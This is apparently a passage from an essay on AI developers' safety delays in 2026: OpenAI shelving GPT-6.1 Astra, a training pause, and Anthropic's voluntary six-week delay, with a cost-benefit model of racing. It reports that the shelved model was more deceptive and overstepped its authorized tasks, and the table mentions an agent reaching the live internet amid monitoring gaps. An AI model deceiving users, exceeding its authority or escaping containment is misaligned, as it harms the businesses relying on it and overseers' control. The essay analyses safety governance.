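OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

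Test results forced the decision, rather than an outside disaster involving this model, so the decision is better evidence than the September pause that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. It also resembles what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode, which was to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. Impaired judgment or a strong wish to believe that the model was safe would have made the results easier to explain away.

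But the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would give up a model its customers wanted. Businesses have little use for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its authority, so the model's flaws probably reduced what OpenAI could earn from it. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI lost one update and perhaps a month or two of sales from it. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers liked and that mainly endangered people other than its customers.

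OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If the slowdown continues when no incident is fresh in people's minds, that will be stronger evidence that the rules themselves are having an effect.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

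Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he was proposing for legislation. Anthropic's rules allowed these actions but did not require them. The delay is therefore the best example in 2026 of a developer choosing to wait without an alarming event or a binding rule.

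Anthropic may have decided that the extra work was worth the lost time. It may have hoped that other companies and lawmakers would follow, which would fit Amodei's belief in a race to the top. It may also have wanted to answer its critics, since the announcement came twelve days after the *MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing. Its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement, and a developer whose judgment was badly impaired by investors' impatience would be unlikely to announce a delay then.

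Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate excludes any effect on laws or rivals. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's delay would matter mainly by leading other developers to do the same. It may also mean that Anthropic gave up little of its lead, in which case the delay is weak evidence that it would accept a large loss.

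The 14-day wait could separately affect how quickly AI speeds up its own development. If a new frontier model arrives every three months, Anthropic's researchers would be without the newest one for about 15% of the time. They would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the newer model's advantage over it.

### How much delay a race allows

These decisions conflict with the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. Gao had said in July that no developer was willing to stop alone, but stopping until rivals agree is very different from waiting a few weeks to fix something.

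| Decision | What prompted it | Length | Did a written rule require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI holds Astra back, August | A possible Critical rating, soon after the Hugging Face attack | About four weeks before release | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | The attack and gaps in monitoring | About two weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, September | An agent reaching the live internet | At most 11 days | No capability threshold did, but a safety case had failed |
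| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | A later version came out in November | OpenAI cited internal standards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | No |

The original example can be extended to short delays. Suppose the rival has released and the developer's loss of 12 builds up evenly over a year of waiting. The developer then loses about 1.4 (12 × 6/52) by delaying six weeks. If the delay lets it reduce its own risk of disaster from 10% to 8%, it avoids an expected loss of 2, so the delay is worthwhile even for a purely self-interested developer, although waiting the whole year is not.

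Underestimating the risk makes even short delays look less attractive. A developer that puts the same risk at 3% would see only a 0.6-point benefit in removing a fifth of it, so it would refuse the six-week delay. But it would still accept an 11-day pause, which has a downside of about 0.4 points. OpenAI could therefore have paused in September while still badly underestimating the danger. Anthropic's longer delay is somewhat harder to reconcile with a severe underestimate, unless the delay did it little harm or brought it other benefits.

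The length of the delay a developer accepts is also evidence of how it sees the race. If falling six weeks behind meant losing the full 12, no safety improvement could justify the delay, because even removing the entire 10% risk would save only 10. By delaying anyway, Anthropic acted as if it did not expect those six weeks to decide who wins. It could still race much harder later if it came to believe that six weeks would decide the race.
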